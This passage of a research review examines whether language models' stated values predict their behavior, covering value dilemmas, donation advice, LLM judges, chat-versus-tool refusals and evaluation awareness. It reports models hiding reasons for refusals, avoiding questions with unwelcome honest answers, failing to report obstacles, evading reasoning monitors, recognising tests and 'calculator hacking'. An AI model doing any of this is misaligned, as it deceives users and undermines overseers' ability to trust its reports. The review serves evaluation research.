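A 75% probability of choosing one option over another corresponds to a rating gap of 400 × log₁₀(3), or about 191 points. A gap of zero means 50%, and a gap of 600 means 97%. The Bradley-Terry model, which many studies use, has the same curve in different units. With more than two options, a program finds the ratings that best fit all the choices together. Some models favor whichever option comes first, so researchers swap the order or estimate the effect of order separately.

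The same method can rank values from dilemmas. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) took 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and care, from principles that Anthropic and OpenAI have published for their models. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write dilemmas and label the values behind each action, and used 3,000 of these dilemmas. In one, an AI system discovers that another AI has manipulated its test results, but exposing it would halt trials that are helping terminally ill patients. If the tested model chooses to expose the manipulation, that counts as a win for truthfulness over the values behind the other action. Ratings based on all the dilemmas then rank the values from 1 to 16.

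To get the models' stated rankings of values, Chiu and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1,200 questions about which of two values mattered more. Spearman's rank correlation (*r* calculated on ranks) between the stated rankings and those from the models' choices in dilemmas was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked and first in the dilemmas.

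The negative signs are weak evidence of a real inverse relationship, because with only 16 values a rank correlation has to be beyond about 0.50 in either direction to be distinguishable from chance. The results do suggest that the stated rankings were poor predictors of choices in the dilemmas. Noise in the dilemmas probably doesn't explain this, because Claude's revealed rankings agreed better across five contexts (0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement) than its stated rankings did across five wordings (0.55).

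The revealed ranking depends partly on how the dilemmas were written. Elo ratings adjust for which values each value competed against, but not for how much was at stake. If the privacy violations in the dilemmas are mostly serious and the benefits weighed against them are modest, privacy will rank first even if the model gives it no more weight than other values.

### What a neutral answer changes

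Both of Chiu's tests forced the model to pick a side. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with 24 models. They sometimes let the models answer that two options were equal or that it depends, and left these neutral answers out of the rankings.

When models had to choose in both the stated questions and the dilemmas, the correlations between their stated priorities and their choices varied widely. When they could stay neutral only on the stated questions, the correlations rose markedly, for example from about 0.2 to 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. When they could also stay neutral in the dilemmas, the correlations fell to around zero or below for many models.

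The answer format alone can change how closely a model's stated priorities match its choices. Suppose a model's forced choices in dilemmas rank truthfulness first, then privacy, care and creativity. When asked to state its priorities, it has firm views on only two pairs, preferring truthfulness to creativity and privacy to care. For the other four pairs, it picks whichever value comes first alphabetically unless it can decline to choose.

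| Value | Rank in dilemmas | Stated wins, forced choice | Stated wins, neutral allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 1 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| Privacy | 2 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| Care | 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| Creativity | 4 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| Rank correlation with dilemmas | | 0.00 | 0.89 |

Suppose the model can stay neutral in the dilemmas too, and does so in all but two. In one, a novelist wants an invented detail, and the model chooses creativity over truthfulness. In the other, someone's life is in danger, and the model chooses care over privacy. Care and creativity now rank above truthfulness and privacy, and the correlation with the last column becomes −1, even though the model's priorities are the same in all three comparisons.

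The higher correlation therefore shows that stated priorities predict forced choices better, but only when we leave out the pairs on which the model has no clear view. This excludes many pairs, since models gave neutral answers to between 48% and 100% of the questions about their stated priorities. Wording may also explain part of the increase, because the new questions asked explicitly about conflicts between values and most of Chiu's did not.

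The third result matters for deployment, where a model can often hedge or ask for more information. A ranking based on forced choices may therefore describe decisions the model would avoid making.

Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking in its system prompt and told it to follow that order strictly in the dilemmas. This rarely brought the models' choices closer to their rankings, and it made the match worse for the Claude models. Perhaps the models could not apply a list of 16 values, or the value labels did not capture the considerations that affected their choices. In either case, a low correlation between a model's ranking and its choices does not necessarily mean that the model misreported its priorities.

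### Preferences about where to donate

Stated preferences did much better in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute. It tested five leading models from two developers, without naming them, on 72 entities to which someone might donate. For each of the 2,556 possible pairs, the researchers asked five times which entity had the more positive impact on the world. Each entity started at 1,500 points and gained or lost 32 for each win above or below half of its comparisons, which essentially ranks the entities by number of wins. When the models ranked 36 of the entities directly, those rankings correlated with the pairwise rankings at 0.91 to 0.92.

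The researchers then measured behavior in separate queries. A user who had won $1,000 asked which of two entities to give it to, and another asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 entities. To measure refusals, the researchers repeated each two-entity question until the model gave a usable answer, up to 100 times. They also gave the models reading questions from the BoolQ test, in prompts where the user promised to donate the prize for a correct answer to a named entity.

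The table shows how closely each behavior tracked the stated preferences. A positive figure for refusals means the model refused more often when the question involved entities it ranked low.

| Model | Paired donation advice | Dividing $100,000 | Refusing to advise | Reading accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
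| D | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.66 | −0.24 |
| E | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.81 | −0.10 |

The correlations for advice are among the highest in research on model self-reports, but the advice question comes close to repeating the preference question. Someone who has just judged which charity does more good will usually recommend that one. The prompt about dividing $100,000 also asked the model to give more to the "more useful" entities. The paired preferences matched paired advice slightly better than they matched the models' own direct rankings. The correlations therefore mainly show that the models judge the entities consistently when the question changes from impact to giving, which is closer to a reliability check than to predicting a new kind of behavior.

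Refusals are a better test, because the preference question did not mention refusing. A user asking about a less-preferred entity was less likely to get an answer, and the model's explanation could hide the reason. Models C, D and E said the choice was personal in 96% to 99% of refusals involving the most-preferred entities. For the least-preferred entities, that share fell to between 51% and 61%, and the models more often claimed they had to stay neutral.

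The link with refusals could also arise because entities that models rank low may be more controversial, and training may teach models to avoid giving advice on controversial subjects. Slama and colleagues acknowledge that their correlations do not establish cause. They also had no outside forecast for comparison, so someone who knew only the entities' reputations might have predicted the refusals equally well.

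Stated preferences had little practical effect on the quality of help. Models B and C answered more reading questions correctly when a preferred entity would benefit, but model C's accuracy rose only from 88.9% to 89.5%. Model D tended to answer more correctly when a less-preferred entity would benefit, and the remaining two models showed no clear relationship. Refusal results were also mixed. Model C refused more often when a less-preferred entity would benefit (0.69), and model D refused more often when a preferred one would (−0.54).

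The researchers also gave the models longer tasks that required tools, including hacking challenges, and compared performance between each model's five most-preferred and five least-preferred entities. Performance did not differ significantly for any model, although the test was too small to rule out a slight difference.

### Preferences as incentives

Those tasks may have left little room for preferences to affect performance. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about a later experiment, reports that telling models to give their "absolute best effort" did not raise their scores on standard science, mathematics and coding tests. If a model already performs as well as it can on such questions, offering it a reward it prefers cannot improve its score.

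The experiment in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) used four writing tasks on which models can do better: essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The researchers first had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people or animals. Ratings fitted to these choices correctly predicted an average of 94% of other choices between the same kinds of outcome.

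The models then wrote entries for a contest. One prompt asked for an essay on replacing street parking with bike lanes and said that if the essay won, a sponsor would fund a project to save 60 giant pandas. Another prompt set the same task but promised an outcome that the model ranked low. Three other language models compared the two texts without seeing the promised outcomes. The researchers repeated the comparison with prompts that differed in other ways.

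| First prompt | Second prompt | How often the first text won |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Less-preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make the greatest effort | No such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

Preferred outcomes did not reliably improve the writing in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the effort instruction improved it in 25. Several checks support this result. Larger gaps in preference did not produce larger gaps in quality, and letting the models reason before writing an essay made no difference. Preferred outcomes also did no better than no outcome at all, so the models were not simply treating two good causes as equally worth the effort.

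A reader of the post objected that the models could probably tell the contest was fake. The author replied that the models' writing did change when the outcome was harmful, even though the prompt was of the same kind. This answers the objection only in part, because a request to help fund a bioweapon may trigger a trained reluctance whether or not the model believes the story.

The null result shows that a consistent ranking of outcomes is poor evidence that a model will work harder for the ones it ranks highly. The stated preferences could still be true, because an assistant should write a good essay whoever benefits, and Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may keep preferences from affecting their work.

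### Broad values and particular cases

Other studies compare general values with choices in everyday situations, and some of the gaps they find arise because the two questions ask about different things. One general question in *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) is whether people care more about looks than money when choosing a partner. In the matching scenario, the model plays Peter, who must choose between two women. A model could say yes to the general question and have Peter choose the richer woman without contradicting itself, because the general question is about other people. Gu and colleagues also found that small changes in a scenario often changed the choice, which makes choices hard to predict from a general principle.

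*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) compared models' stated values with their choices on the same subjects. The study paired 12 countries with 11 topics to make 132 scenarios, such as health in Nigeria, and combined each scenario with 56 values from Schwartz's theory. A language model wrote two actions for each combination, one expressing the value and one rejecting it, for a total of 14,784 actions. Seven models then stated their view of each value in each scenario and, separately, chose between the two actions.

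The study reports a substantial gap between models' stated values and their choices, but its main score makes the gap look larger than it is. The score, F1, is twice the number of cases in which a model rejected a value in both tasks, divided by the total number of rejections across the two tasks. It ranged from 0.18 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o mini. F1 excludes cases in which a model accepted the value in both tasks, although models accepted most values. When all cases are counted, statements and actions conflicted only 14% to 19% of the time. By comparison, if a model accepted 75% of values in each task but its two answers were unrelated, they would conflict in 37.5% of cases.

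The stated views were therefore informative, although some of the agreement comes from values that models nearly always accept. They were less reliable when a model rejected a value. In 1,385 of the 1,421 cases where GPT-3.5 Turbo's choice conflicted with its stated view, it rejected the value and then chose the action expressing it. The actions were also ones a person might take, such as deciding which doctor the family should see, so the choices are weak evidence of how an assistant behaves.

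*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker link between stated values and choices when several values competed. Ten models and 55 people completed a 40-item values questionnaire, then chose among four actions expressing different values in situations taken from Reddit posts. The full set had 3,000 situations and 15,000 questions. The correlation between a value's questionnaire score and how often it was chosen over others was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the 47 people who passed the attention checks. Each comparison covered only ten values, so neither figure is precise, and the difference between models and people is too small to interpret.

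The choices of any two models correlated at 0.99 or higher, so there were almost no differences between models for their self-reports to predict. The average human choices also correlated with the models' at 0.99. This suggests that the results depended heavily on which options were sensible advice, regardless of who was choosing.

Altruism gives a similarly uncertain picture. Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, measured it in 24 models in three ways:

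- In a self-report of 15 statements, the models' average score was 77.5% of the way up the scale.
- In 17 scenarios with a forced choice, they chose the option that benefited others 65.6% of the time.
- In a test of implicit associations, they sorted words such as "generous" and "greedy" into self-interest and concern for others, and nearly always linked the good words with others.

The correlation with the models' choices was 0.36 for self-reports and 0.22 for the word test. Neither was statistically significant, and with 24 models, the self-report result is compatible with anything from no relationship to a strong one (−0.04 to 0.66). The word test is a weak measure of hidden attitudes because the human version relies on reaction times, which models don't have. The version used here mostly tests knowledge of what the words mean.

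Andric interprets the 12-point gap between self-reports and choices as overconfidence, but, as in Taubenfeld's study, the two scales are not directly comparable. In some choices, the answer scored as selfish was also a sensible one. One choice was whether a friend should swim out to a drowning stranger or wait for help, and a careful adviser might well recommend waiting. In a pilot study with a balanced third option, every model chose that option every time. As in Mahajan's dilemmas, the measured preferences appeared only because the final test removed the answer the models would otherwise have given.

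Medical decisions allow a more exact comparison because the trade-off can be expressed as a number. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 how likely it was that a patient had a condition. Separately, they asked the models to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. The two answers together show how a model weighs a missed illness against a false alarm. If deferring is not an option and a model starts diagnosing the condition at a probability of 20%, it treats a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm, because the expected harms are equal at that threshold (0.20 × 4 = 0.80 × 1).

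All the models did poorly at describing the trade-off that best explained their own decisions. Yamin and colleagues report that the revealed trade-offs described the models' actions substantially better than the stated ones. The revealed trade-offs had an advantage because the researchers fitted them to the models' decisions. But the researchers also asked the models about the same trade-off that the decisions involved, so a vague question is less likely to explain the mismatch.

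### Choices that the model has to carry out

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Revealed Preferences* that choices in hypothetical dilemmas are not truly revealed preferences because they have no consequences. They had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose. The tasks included answering questions from Quora, doing professional work, and completing a shorter or longer version of the same exercise.

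Most models chose the shorter version more often for tedious exercises, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors. The tendency was stronger in more capable models. Nearly all the models also preferred questions that invited the kind of writing they produced when free to write anything, often reflective essays on subjects such as memory. The gap between the most and least popular types of question was typically more than 600 Elo points.

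Honesty is the most relevant case for the study of values. Models tended to avoid questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, with an effect of −310 Elo points. This means a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because the model avoids the unwelcome truth without having to flatter anyone. A model could say it values honesty and answer honestly whenever it has to, yet still avoid these questions when it has a choice.

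The models may instead be avoiding other features of questions with unwelcome answers, and language models supplied the labels. A longer task takes a person more time and effort, but it is unclear whether it burdens a model at all. The models were also not asked to predict or state these preferences beforehand, so the results can't show whether self-reports would have revealed them.

### Which behavior stated priorities predict

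A model's stated priorities best predict its judgments when the question about priorities and the later decision involve the same options and nearly the same standard, most clearly in donation advice. Stated priorities can also predict related behavior that the question did not mention, such as refusals to advise, although the options' reputations may explain that link.

Stated value priorities have not proved useful for predicting the quality of a model's work. Comparing the work directly is a better way to check whether a model does worse work for causes it ranks low. A general ranking of values is also a weak basis for predicting decisions in dilemmas, where what is at stake depends on the details and the model may prefer not to choose.

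A developer who wants to predict a model's choices from its stated priorities should therefore ask about the specific options, let the model say it has no clear preference, and not count that answer as a prediction. Deployed models also make choices without being asked to choose, such as which part of a long task to do first or which problem to leave out of a report. None of these studies tested whether stated priorities predict these choices.

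## Ratings by observers and behavioral tests

External ratings of a model's values, like self-reports, need to be checked against its behavior. An observer may misread a conversation, and a test may differ so much from real use that its results don't apply to it.

### Observer reports by language models

Huang and Hadfi (2025), in *Beyond Self-Reports*, adapted psychologists' observer reports by having language models play both the person and the observers:

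1. They created 100 subjects by giving GPT-4o a random name, age and gender. Each subject also had a level from 1 to 6 on each of the Big Five traits, which the prompt expressed in adjectives such as "timid, silent, unsociable".
2. They gave each subject 15 observers, also played by GPT-4o: five friends, five relatives and five colleagues. The observers did not see the adjectives.
3. GPT-4o wrote five everyday scenarios for each pair, and the subject and observer acted them out in conversation. In one, a mentor asks for advice on sharing out a project's resources.
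4. The subject and its observers rated the subject on the same 50-item questionnaire. The subject still had the adjectives in its prompt, while each observer had its own five conversations. Huang and Hadfi then averaged the 15 observers' ratings.

They also recruited 16 people, who each read five conversations and rated the subject on the same questionnaire. The table shows the rank correlations.

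| Trait | Self-report and assigned level | Observers and assigned level | Self-report and human rating | Observers and human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.97 | 0.55 | −0.25 | 0.48 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Extraversion | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Agreeableness | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Neuroticism | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.42 |

The observers agreed with the human raters more than the self-reports did on openness, agreeableness and neuroticism, and slightly less on the other two traits. When Huang and Hadfi repeated the study with Qwen2.5 and Llama-3, the observers agreed more in nine of ten comparisons. With 16 human raters, no single difference means much, but the direction was fairly consistent. The observers' ratings were also closer in level to the human ratings. On agreeableness, GPT-4o's self-reports differed from the human ratings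 by an average of 1.19 points on a five-point scale, while its observers' ratings differed by 0.47.

The self-reports correlate at about 0.95 with the assigned levels, but the subjects may only be repeating their prompts. A subject that has just read that it is "timid, silent, unsociable" can deny being the life of the party without knowing anything about how it behaves. One subject, Ethan, had the lowest assigned level of agreeableness and rated itself 1.7. In conversation it was hesitant but cooperative, and its observers rated it 3.0 on average.

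Ethan's case was typical. On average, subjects rated their own agreeableness 0.91 points lower than their observers did. Huang and Hadfi suspect that post-training biases the self-reports. Post-training could equally have affected the behavior. The model may repeat a disagreeable description of itself but still talk like a polite assistant.

The human raters read the same kind of conversations that the observers had taken part in, so their agreement with the observers shows that GPT-4o interprets a conversation much as people do. It does not show that either GPT-4o or the human raters could predict what the subject would do next. To test that, the researchers would have had to measure the subject's later behavior, such as how often an "agreeable" subject agrees to an inconvenient request, and compare it with ratings made beforehand.

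Huang and Hadfi found that the benefit of adding observers leveled off after five to seven. The formula for the reliability of averaged ratings predicts this pattern. If any two observers' ratings correlate at 0.50, the average has a reliability of 0.83 with five observers, 0.88 with seven, and only 0.94 with 15. Each new observer also added five new conversations, so some of the improvement may come from seeing more behavior rather than from having more observers.

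Five to seven observers were enough for stable correlations between the observers' ratings and both the assigned personality and the self-reports. Openness remained the hardest trait to judge regardless of the number of observers. Huang and Hadfi did not report how the number of observers affected agreement with people. All the observers were the same model as the subject, so they probably shared some errors.

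### What human raters notice

Human raters can also talk to the model themselves. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM "Self-report"?*, created 500 chatbots with different personalities and compared the chatbots' questionnaire answers with the impressions of people who had talked to them. The answers correlated only weakly with the personalities people perceived and with the quality of the interaction. This was early evidence against using questionnaires to check a chatbot's design, but the models are old, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

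Contreras found a similar gap in models from early 2026, without assigning them personalities. Across his five qualities, self-reports and human ratings had an average correlation of only 0.09. For example, Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less cautious than the average model, but people rated its replies as 1.9 standard deviations more cautious than average.

People recognize some of a chatbot's characteristics more accurately than others. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), a study of how a chatbot's personality affects donations, 193 people tried to identify a chatbot's assigned characteristics after a three-minute conversation. They recognized its attitude very accurately. The published test result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.88 between the intended and perceived attitude. They were less accurate about its authority and style of reasoning in some combinations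 of characteristics.

Human raters also let one impression influence another, which psychologists call the halo effect. In *Robots with Attitudes* (2025), people read a conversation with either an agreeable chatbot or a less agreeable one. The agreeable chatbot was rated as more conscientious (5.5 against 4.3), more emotionally stable (5.4 against 3.3) and more intelligent. Some of this difference may be accurate, since the agreeable chatbot may really have sounded calmer. But a user who likes a model's manner could easily credit it with values that the conversation never tested.

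### Language models as judges

People are too slow and expensive to read millions of conversations, so researchers often use a language model as a judge. They give it a transcript, a description of what to look for and a scale, and it returns a score. The alignment judge in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) scores each transcript on 22 kinds of misaligned behavior.

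Researchers must then turn scores into rates. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) counts a reply as misaligned if its coherence score is above 50 and its behavior score is below 30. With such a cutoff, a slightly stricter judge can report far more misbehavior from the same transcripts. The study therefore uses two judges from different model families, calculates the change in misbehavior according to each judge, and averages the two. This method doesn't require both judges to use the scale in the same way.

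*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), a study of value expression, compared its judges with human raters. One judge rated how strongly a reply emphasized particular values, on a scale from 1 to 6. When the researchers steered replies toward certain values, human raters scored those values slightly higher, by 0.19 points, and scored other values about the same. The judge's ratings tracked the human ratings across 3,060 pairs. This supports using the judge to detect which values a text expresses, though a model can express a value and still act against it.

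The study also had 52 people check a judge that used a five-point scale. Weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.21 between the judge and a person but only 0.10 between two people. A judge can agree with people better than they agree with each other because its ratings are less noisy. If we treat kappa as a correlation, the highest agreement a judge could reach with one person is about √0.10, or 0.32, and this judge reached roughly two-thirds of that. But the human ratings are too inconsistent to provide strong evidence that the judge is right.

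Contreras's test is better because he combined many human ratings for each model. His judges, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, used the same statements as the human raters. The last column shows the noise ceiling for each quality.

| Quality | Self-report and human ratings | Judges and human ratings | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
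| Caution | −0.14 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.56 |

The judges did better than self-reports on all five qualities and came fairly close to the ceiling on four. With 25 models, each correlation is uncertain, but the judges' average of 0.51 is far above the self-reports' average of 0.09. However, like Huang and Hadfi's observers, the judges were describing behavior they had seen rather than predicting new behavior.

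Model judges may be even better at assessing people's personalities. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research by Wright and colleagues (2026) in which models judged people's personalities at least as accurately as their acquaintances did. But that research measured accuracy against people's self-reports, and chatbots' self-reports cannot safely serve as the same standard for chatbots. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style* therefore treats its judges' scores as estimates of the personality a model appears to have in conversation.

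Judges have known biases. They can favor longer answers, or the first of two answers they compare. In an example of the length bias, Contreras found that the judges' verbosity ratings correlated at 0.87 with the number of words in the replies, while the human ratings correlated at only 0.44. People seem to have distinguished long answers from needlessly long ones more often than the judges did. Researchers can swap the order of answers or control for length, but they first have to know that the bias exists.

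Models can also favor their own text. This is a particular problem when comparing self-reports with external ratings, because a model that judges its own replies is not fully external. Contreras did not let any judge rate models from its own developer. In Huang and Hadfi's main experiment, GPT-4o played both the subjects and the observers, so a preference for its own style could have raised the observers' ratings.

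Using judges from several developers does not remove the biases they share. Contreras found a possible example in ratings of responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with the request). Models' self-reports of responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with human ratings, and the difference remained after he controlled for length and formatting. The self-reports and the judges' ratings may both reflect an idea of a good assistant that people don't share. This evidence is only suggestive, because the difference was barely significant (p = 0.04) and he did not correct for multiple comparisons. If the difference is real, a researcher who validates self-reports against model judges would wrongly conclude that the self-reports work well, and adding more judges would not reveal the mistake.

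### From refusing in chat to acting with tools

A judge may read a transcript correctly and still give a poor forecast, because the model behaves differently in another setting. One important change of setting is connecting a chat model to tools, which are programs it can call to do things like retrieve a medical record or transfer money. Safety tests have mostly measured whether models refuse harmful requests in text.

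Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested whether those refusals carry over. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, in matched sets of three. The first prompt in each set was a request in ordinary chat, the second was the same request with tools available, and the third added pressure or wording designed to get around the model's safeguards. Half the sets contained harmful requests and half contained benign ones.

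The researchers scored the tool calls with 20 fixed rules rather than a judge. A rule might flag a call that asks for protected patient data or enters "skip_approval" where an approval number belongs. The rules flagged between 1.4% and 3.4% of the benign runs with tools, so false alarms can explain only a small part of the results.

Their main measure is the share of requests that a model refused in chat but answered with an unsafe tool call when it had tools. For comparison, the table shows how often the model made unsafe tool calls for requests it had not refused in chat, which we can calculate from the published rates.

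| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after no chat refusal | Unsafe call after chat refusal | Unsafe call after chat refusal, pressured wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 62% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 41% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 48% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 24% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 14% | 10% | 10% |

Under normal prompts, the models made unsafe calls less often for requests they had refused in chat, and Llama's rate was half as high. But across individual requests, the correlation between refusing in chat and avoiding an unsafe call is only about 0.24 for Llama and between 0.06 and 0.14 for the others. The chat test was also a poor way to rank the models. Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often in chat, but Qwen made unsafe calls for about twice as many of the requests it had refused as Llama did.

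Command R's low figures may reflect infrequent tool use rather than safer choices. It called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It also used tools for only 40% of benign requests, compared with 83% for Llama. An evaluator who counted only unsafe calls could mistake a model that rarely uses tools for a careful one.

The tools alone do not explain the gap. The chat prompts did not mention tools, while the other prompts told the model to use particular ones, which may have made the requests seem more routine. The gap also shrank when the system prompt contained explicit safety reminders instead of being neutral. Under normal wording, it fell from 37% to 11% for Llama and from 25% to 3% for Gemma, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen. Evaluators should therefore test a model with the tools and system prompt it will have when deployed.

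All five models have open weights and are much less capable than the leading models of late 2026, so the size of the gap may be different in the leading models. But according to Gupta and colleagues, *Mind the GAP*, an earlier study by Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), found the same kind of mismatch.

A model's activations may give a better warning of unsafe tool use than its refusals in chat. Gupta and colleagues found an activation pattern in each model that distinguishes harmful requests from benign ones, and in four of the five models it became weaker when tools were available. When one safe and one unsafe run are picked at random, the pattern is weaker in the unsafe run 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the model. Restoring the pattern to its strength in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of unsafe calls, mostly because the model stopped using tools rather than using them more safely.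 The weaker pattern therefore explains only part of the gap between a model's refusals in chat and its behavior with tools.

### When a model recognizes the test

A test can also mislead because the model recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers can study this evaluation awareness by asking a model whether a conversation is a test, or by searching its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) for remarks about being tested. They can also look for metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or oversee the model.

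Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used all three measures at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They compared GPT-5.2's behavior in real ChatGPT conversations with its behavior in standard tests. The standard tests included tests of scheming, where a model secretly pursues its own aims, and of reward hacking, where it gets a good score by cheating.

| Conversations | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
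|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

When asked, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 recognized practically every test, often from obvious clues such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". But in the reward-hacking tests, the model being tested mentioned an alignment test in only 1.2% of cases. A chain of thought that doesn't mention a test is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't recognized one. A model can also recognize a test and behave exactly as it would elsewhere, so these figures don't measure how much recognition changed the results.

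The problem continues in current models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. They took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

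OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the release, also records more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra knew it was being evaluated. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes this finding and another that, in some tests, the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The drop in improper actions could mean that the model has become safer or that it more often recognizes a simulated workplace, and the test scores alone cannot show which. The increase in unreported obstacles is harder to explain as good behavior put on for a test.

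OpenAI had already pointed out this difficulty for the previous model. In a September update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it added that a lack of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable across settings. It advised readers to consider the results together with the remaining failures, the findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring.

### Comparing tests with behavior after release

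Developers can check a test most directly by comparing its results with what the model does after release. Williams and colleagues did this with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They also tried to build a better test by simulating deployment. They took real conversations with an older model, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. A GPT-5 grader then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, from sexual content to deceiving users about tool use. After release, the same grader measured how often each kind occurred in real conversations.

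The simulated conversations were hard to tell from real ones. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real ones.

OpenAI's existing tests cover only disallowed content and use challenging prompts, which are real prompts that have previously led models to misbehave. In 13 cases involving disallowed content, the rate of a misbehavior changed by at least half between releases. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, while the challenging prompts did so in seven, about what guessing would achieve. Challenging prompts can show that a failure is possible, but these results give little reason to use them to forecast whether it will become more common.

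Across 60 combinations of misbehavior and release, the simulation's forecasts correlated with the measured rates at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a tenfold difference counts the same whether the rates are high or low. Some kinds of misbehavior are many times more common than others, so a forecaster can get a high correlation just by knowing which kinds are common. Individual forecasts were often wrong by a factor of two or more.

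A stricter test is to compare the simulation with a forecast that each rate will stay the same as in the previous release. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this forecast on only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, and it was not better overall. It did better where the rate had changed by at least half, and was more accurate in eight of those 11 cases. The simulation is therefore mainly useful for detecting changes.

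The largest error was in predicting calculator hacking, OpenAI's term for when a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched for information. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments rather than to changes in what users asked. An audit of simulated conversations would still have revealed the behavior before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it.

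Tools are hard to simulate because their results depend on files and services outside the conversation, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had another language model produce the tools' results instead. They tried this on conversations between OpenAI employees and the company's coding agent, Codex. When the simulator had little extra information, a model trying to pick out the real conversation was wrong only 11.6% of the time. When the researchers gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only access to network services, the model was wrong 49.5% of the time, nearly the 50% expected from guessing.

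Because the same grader scored the simulated and the real conversations, the forecasts could match the measured rates even if both were wrong. If the grader misses a subtle form of deception before release, it will probably miss it after release too. The 20 categories are also kinds of misbehavior rather than choices between conflicting goods, so the study is better evidence about how often known failures occur than about a model's values.

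Outsiders rarely have access to private conversations, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) considers whether public ones could be used instead. In the larger study, Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. With these older conversations, the simulation correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons. Its forecasts of rates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when it used recent private data. Outside evaluators can therefore make useful but less accurate forecasts of chat behavior. The study did not test whether public data would work for agents that use tools.

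Developers can also use failures during real use to improve their tests. After incidents with a model designed for long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built tests from the failures. It reports that improving the model's results on these tests led to safer behavior after deployment. This is encouraging evidence that improvements on realistic tests can carry over to real use, but OpenAI also strengthened other safeguards at the same time, which may explain some of the safer behavior.

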